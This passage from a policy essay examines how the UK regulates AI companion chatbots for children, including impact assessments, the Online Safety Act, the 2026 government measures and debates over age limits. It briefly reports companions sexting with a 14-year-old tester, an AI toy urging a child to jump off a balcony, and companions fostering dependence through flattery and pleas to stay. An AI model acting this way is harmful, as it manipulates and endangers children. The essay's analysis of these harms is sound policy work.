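6. Changes. The assessors recommend leaving memory off until the user turns it on, letting her read and erase it, and deleting it after 30 days. The character may send reminders that she has asked for, but may not claim to miss her.
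7. Monitoring. The company decides in advance what would count as a warning sign, such as a rise in use after midnight, and who must act on it.
8. Publication. It publishes the results in language that a 13-year-old can follow, including any recommendations that managers rejected.

A data protection assessment should reveal that the app has no date for deleting data, but it could easily overlook the "I missed you" message, because the app needs almost no personal data to send it.

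### Would assessments change products?

The imaginary company assesses its product honestly. A real one would know how much money the "I missed you" message brings in, and that might bias its assessment. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a warning from Lisa Payne, a specialist in child policy, that busy officials may treat these assessments as a burden and use them to justify decisions they have already made. Payne was writing about governments, which don't have a company's financial interest in selling an app. In *Child Rights Impact Assessment as a policy improvement tool* (2019), Payne also notes that the available evaluations raise questions about the quality of governments' assessments. Between June 2015 and May 2017, the Scottish Government published 18 assessments that found a positive or neutral effect on children. Mukherjee and colleagues mention none that found a negative effect.

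They propose putting outside pressure on companies. Investors could require an assessment before funding a start-up, and public bodies could require one before buying a product. Atabey and colleagues want the law to make assessments compulsory. Even then, a company would be assessing itself unless somebody independent checked the work, which is a good reason to combine assessments with mandatory testing before launch.

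Companies also have reasons not to publish their assessments. Erwin-Rose, Darnton and Ogunleye, in *Child Rights Impact Assessments in Relation to the Digital Environment*, reviewed industry practice for the consultancy BSR in a project with UNICEF. They found that few companies use these assessments, and half of the eight they examined were confidential. Firmino found that none of the companion apps she reviewed disclosed one. Companies told BSR's researchers that they worried about reputation, confidentiality and legal liability. The worry about liability is understandable, because if a company records a risk of dependence, a child who later becomes dependent could use that record as evidence in a lawsuit. Atabey and colleagues nevertheless want companies to explain in public transparency reports how they protect children's rights.

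Erwin-Rose and colleagues also found little guidance on what to do when rights conflict. If a user of the imaginary app says she is thinking of hurting herself, deleting the conversation after 30 days protects her privacy, but keeping a record might enable an adult to help her. UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* now offers companies, including AI developers, a spreadsheet and step-by-step instructions. These can help assessors be thorough, but someone still has to decide how long to keep the conversation.

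A more basic weakness is that there is little evidence the assessments work. Mukherjee and colleagues list this among the method's problems, but they think the method could make a real difference if companies used it well and evaluated the results openly. A useful test would compare products before and after an assessment and count how many of the recommendations the company carried out.

For a 2025 article also called *Child rights impact assessment*, Livingstone and Pothong interviewed designers and developers and reviewed what technology companies do. They found many barriers to these assessments and only partial use of them. Good practice was most evident where governments had introduced data protection rules, and among telecommunications companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. Livingstone and Pothong recommend that the groups involved work together more to make assessments more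 common and more effective. Their findings suggest that few companies will carry out assessments without pressure. *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design* (Pothong and Livingstone, 2025) adds that costs limit what developers can do for children's rights, and that developers tend to know more about child protection than about the other rights. The maker of a small companion app is therefore unlikely to pay for an assessment that the law doesn't require.

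Governments have been more willing to try child rights impact assessments. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*, the Scottish Government assessed its guidance on AI in schools and used the audit of the five tools as one of only four pieces of evidence. The assessment brought research on children's data to the officials responsible for the guidance, but it did not require MagicSchool or Grammarly to remove any trackers.

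## Safety rules, age limits or parental controls for companion chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, is the main law that determines whether a company must make a chatbot safe for British children. Parliament wrote the Act with social media, search engines and pornography sites in mind, and some AI companions fall outside it.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

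The Act places duties on services where users share material with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot falls under the Act if it fits one of these definitions or is part of a service that does, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).

| Chatbot | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
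|---|---|---|
| Built into a social media app | Yes | It belongs to a service where users share material |
| Searches several websites before it answers | Yes | It works as a search service |
| Can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Yes | The provider must use highly effective age assurance |
| Talks only to its user, does not search and cannot produce pornography | No | It fits none of the definitions |

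The app in which the lonely 14-year-old confides could belong in the last row. Some of the apps that Firmino tested may too, because Ofcom's summary of the pornography rules mentions images, video and audio but not text. A chatbot that sexts with a child only in text therefore seems to fall outside those rules.

The Act does cover some companion chatbots. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a companion service with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom is investigating whether Novi had the age checks that the law requires of sites that allow pornography, not whether the chatbot makes children dependent on it.

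The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most often. Their providers must deal with illegal content and with content harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder. Rules about content are poorly suited to emotional dependence, since a child can come to depend on a companion whose messages are each harmless.

### What the UK government has decided since February 2026

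In February 2026 the UK government announced new legal powers that would let it act on a consultation within months, rather than wait years for another Act. Parliament granted these powers at the end of April in two Acts. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises both. Under the Crime and Policing Act, ministers can extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, but only to tackle illegal content and serious offences. Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, they can require particular services to bar children below a chosen age or restrict certain features for them. They can also change the age at which children can consent to the use of their data, currently 13, and could set a different age for chatbots.

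Stephenson Harwood warns that the power over illegal content does not cover answers that are dangerous but legal. The firm's example is encouragement to self-harm, although the government had already said in its March consultation document that it was making such content a priority offence. A clearer example might be a companion that praises a girl's crash diet or tells her that her friends don't deserve her. To deal with that, ministers would probably have to use the power to restrict features for children.

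The government announced its first chatbot measures on 15 June. Under-18s will lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and other chatbots will not be able to offer them sexually explicit features or sexual role-play. The law firm CMS (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, spoke of "sexual or romantic role-play", but the government's written summary mentions only sexualised content. A chatbot character who plays a devoted boyfriend without being explicit would fall under Kendall's wording but perhaps not under the written one.

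The government's full response to the consultation, dated July 2026, adds these decisions on chatbots:

- Chatbots must introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18. Experts will advise on how often the breaks should come and how long they should last.
- The government will work with regulators to act against chatbots that give harmful mental health advice. It will consider banning children from particular services if other measures are not enough.
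- All chatbots will have to act on illegal content, including those that the Online Safety Act now misses.
- Parents and children will get more guidance on using chatbots and on their risks.
- Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt.

The response sets no general minimum age for chatbots, although the science and technology department's *Summary of evidence document* (DSIT, 2026) lists age restrictions on them among the options in the consultation. The chatbot measures also do not include safety tests before release or limits on flattery and simulated affection.

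Breaks are poorly suited to the concern people raised with the government. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. A break might get a child to bed, but the chatbot would still mimic friendship when she returned. If it greeted her with "I missed you", the break could even strengthen her attachment.

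Later announcements have focused on other dangers. Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, told Parliament on 8 September that the government would legislate to make large technology companies build protections for children into devices. Her statement, in *Online Safety* (Hansard, 2026), dealt with nude images and did not mention chatbots. On 7 December her department confirmed in *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026) that the minimum age for social media accounts would rise to 16 in May 2027. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) gives the date as 26 May.

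The social media ban will affect some chatbots indirectly. The government plans to follow Australia, whose ban includes Snapchat, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). A 15-year-old who loses her Snapchat account will also lose its chatbot, My AI, which the Online Safety Act covers. She could still use a separate companion app, even though the Act may not cover it.

### The case for safety by design

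Safety by design is the duty to remove foreseeable risks from a product before release instead of leaving users to manage them. In its response to the consultation, 5Rights compares digital services with toys, food, medicines and vehicles, which must meet safety standards before they reach children. It wants companies to be required to show that a digital service meets standards for safety, privacy, transparency and age-appropriate design before they offer it to 13- to 18-year-olds, with separate certificates for younger and older teenagers.

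5Rights makes this argument about social media, but it may suit companions even better, because the company behind a companion controls one whole side of the conversation, whereas a social network carries posts from millions of strangers. An assessor could repeat Firmino's test by telling the app that she is 14 and seeing whether it starts to sext. An app that did would not get a certificate. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model, because the new version might behave differently.

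Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator, gives evidence for this position in his study for the centre, *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives: Phase 2*. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the study covers 108 changes to child safety and privacy between 2024 and 2026 on 70 platforms, including AI chatbots. An earlier report for the centre counted 128 changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2017 and 2024. The largest group of those changes was default protections, such as private accounts for teenagers. In 2024–2026, the largest group at the same four companies was tools that users must operate themselves, such as parental controls. Wood argues that this moves responsibility onto the child.

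The shift may look worse than it is, because some decline in new defaults was likely. A company that has already made teenagers' accounts private can't announce the same improvement again. Wood's team also relied on companies' announcements, policies and answers to its questions. Counting changes gives a minor setting the same weight as a major one and does not show whether either protected anyone. The study found default protections on chatbots, but also that companies often set their own standards for them because the law is unclear.

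Wood recommends independent audits, mandatory child safety tests before high-risk services launch, and an Online Safety Act that explicitly covers AI chatbots. He also wants stronger safety-by-design duties in the Act and better ways for users to take legal action together.

Separate evidence suggests that people tend to keep default settings. The government cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform in which 95% of adults and teenagers still had the protective defaults on at the end. People may behave differently on a platform they care about. But defaults, unlike parental controls, protect children whose parents have never opened the settings menu.

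### The case for exclusion by age

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the researcher Zach Rausch are among those who favour age limits to keep children off companion chatbots. The best argument for such limits is that nobody yet knows how to build a companion that is safe for a child over several years. Design rules could take a long time to write and enforce, and today's 13-year-olds would be adults before researchers could tell whether the rules had worked. Children can wait, because they do not need an artificial friend the way they need a school or a doctor.

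A clear age limit also helps parents, because when they say no they can point to a rule that applies to everyone in the class. In its June statement on social media, the government said it wanted to reset norms, as society has done in treating alcohol as unsuitable for children.

The government's trials of social media limits give some support to this. About 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 took part for four weeks. Some gave up social media apps, others had a daily limit or an overnight curfew, and a control group changed nothing. Those with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated or feared missing out compared with their peers. A ban that also covers those peers should reduce that fear.

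This argument is weaker for companion apps. A teenager without Instagram may miss an invitation to a party, but going without a companion app doesn't exclude her from anything her classmates are doing together. Her parents can therefore refuse the app with less harm to her social life, whether or not there is a national ban. But for the same reason, a ban would take less away from most children.

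Some politicians want safety rules to start with younger children. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 52 MPs and peers called for shops to stop selling toys with AI chatbots until they are proven safe. One toy had reportedly repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony.

### The case for company safeguards and parental controls

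Opponents of broad restrictions say that lawmakers are repeating the mistakes they made with social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, which could cut children off from useful tools. American states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose fears that companies will face a patchwork of rules that protects children poorly.

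This approach is attractive because it can target specific risks. A company could block sexual role-play and refer a suicidal child to a helpline while still allowing homework help. Companies could also act sooner than Parliament. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, before the UK had decided on any measures for chatbots.

However, Character.AI acted after several lawsuits, which suggests that companies need outside pressure. Many parents in the Australian survey did not know that their child had used a companion chatbot, so they were unlikely to have set parental controls on it. Wood found little independently audited evidence that such controls work or that many families use them.

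Some children also have good reasons to keep a conversation private from their parents. One young person told the government that being online helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they "can't come out to anyone in real life". A control that alerts parents to sensitive topics could put such a child in more danger than the chatbot does.

Ambrose shares Livingstone's distrust of panic about new technology but puts more faith in industry standards, while Livingstone looks to governments.

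### Livingstone, the centre and 5Rights on bans

Livingstone has made no known public statement on whether the law should bar children from AI companions, or on the government's chatbot measures. People and organisations close to her differ in their positions. Her LSE colleague Mariya Stoilova says children ask for safeguards, "not bans". 5Rights wants a legal minimum age of 13 for social media. Livingstone sat on the scientific review panel for the guidance that advises parents to keep under-fives away from AI tools.

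These views are compatible. The guidance advises parents about toddlers and doesn't forbid anything. The centre interviewed teenagers about generative AI, and under the Convention teenagers should have more freedom than toddlers. Livingstone reviewed the science behind the guidance, but that did not commit her to supporting a ban at any age.

5Rights has a harder time explaining its own position. It opposes a minimum age of 16 partly because age limits do not change how a service works, but the same is true of a limit at 13. It answers that children under 13 are less able to understand profiling and persuasive design, and that everyone above that age should get a certified product. This is reasonable as long as certification exists, but if Parliament set a minimum age of 13 without requiring certification, teenagers would be left with the services they have now.

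Stoilova's claim about what children want also needs some care. According to DCMS, two-thirds of young people in the government's consultation agreed that under-16s should not be allowed to use at least some social media platforms. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that young people at seven government events asked most often for labels on AI-generated content, but found no mention of labels in the government's response. Children may well want both safeguards on chatbots and a ban on some social media.

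### Do age limits take the pressure off companies?

5Rights argues that a higher age limit would draw attention to who gets in and away from the commercial incentives that cause harm. A company that has officially excluded children can say it has no duty to design for them. Children who get in anyway then use a product made for adults, which is especially dangerous with companion chatbots because so many are sexual.

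Losing all its teenage users can also give a company a reason to build something that regulators will let them use, provided that the law offers a way back in. Under 5Rights' own plan, a service without a certificate could not admit 13- to 18-year-olds, which in practice is a ban that the company can end by improving the product. The social media ban offers no such route for under-16s on the affected platforms, though DCMS says that companies could create separate spaces designed for children.

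### Does age assurance work?

An age limit works only as well as the check that enforces it. Wood's team found 12 forms of age assurance in use, including estimates from a photograph of the user's face, but 11 platforms relied on self-declaration alone. The government's response cites a 2026 survey by Internet Matters in which 32% of children admitted getting around an age check. The most common methods were giving a false birth date (13%) and using somebody else's account (9%). Better checks should stop most false birth dates, but they will do less to stop a 14-year-old from using her brother's tablet after he has passed the check.

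Ministers decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, which can help users avoid British rules by hiding their location. According to polling cited in the response, children who use VPNs mostly do so to protect their privacy. The trade association techUK warned the government that age limits on VPNs would raise privacy and civil liberties concerns.

Safety by design usually requires age checks too. 5Rights can issue separate certificates for younger and older teenagers only if companies know roughly how old each user is, so it supports robust age assurance up to 18. Even a compulsory break for under-18s requires companies to identify those users. The only way to avoid age checks is to make the product safe enough for a child and give adults the same version, which many of them would object to. Livingstone's complaint about companies collecting children's data also applies to age checks, since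 a careless check would give companies more of it.

### What would children lose?

Whether the law should exclude children depends on which chatbots it covers. A ban on every chatbot would take a useful tool from a pupil with dyslexia or a child practising a foreign language. Most children would lose little if only dedicated companions were banned, but they could still confide in ChatGPT.

The children who would lose most from a ban may also be those at greatest risk. Companions were more popular among Australian children with a mental health condition, and a ban would take them away without providing a counsellor instead. Some children might move to a foreign app with no safeguards. The government acknowledged in its consultation document that restrictions could push children towards less regulated sites. It is also expanding youth clubs, sport and music, which could help, though these aren't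 available to a child who can't sleep at night.

### Who has to prove what?

Ambrose wants lawmakers to respond to documented harms, which leaves critics to provide the evidence. The 52 MPs and peers want the makers of AI toys to prove that the toys are safe. In its June statement, the government required much less than proof, promising to act "if something looks like it could cause real harm".

The government has applied that test unevenly. Its expert panel's preliminary view was that the harm from social media is small on average across all young people, though some are badly affected and features that encourage excessive use are a credible concern. The government chose a social media ban, but chose breaks and restrictions on sexual content for chatbots, where researchers have much less evidence of any kind. It wants children to keep the benefits of AI, but it also heard about the benefits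 of social media.

Before launch, a company can show that its chatbot refuses sexual role-play with a child, gives a suicidal user the right helpline number and doesn't plead with users to stay when they say goodbye. But it can't show that ten years of use will do no harm, because nobody has used these products for that long. Requiring such proof would in effect ban companion chatbots for a generation, while waiting for proof of harm before acting would leave children exposed to the risk in the meantime.

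The harm from restricting a safe feature also varies by feature. A 14-year-old would lose very little if regulators stopped a chatbot from telling her that it missed her, and later research showed that the message was harmless. But a dyslexic pupil might fall behind at school if they took away a safe tool that helps her read. It would make sense to ask companies for proof of safety before they give children features like the chatbot's message, and to ask regulators for evidence of harm before they remove tools like the reading aid.
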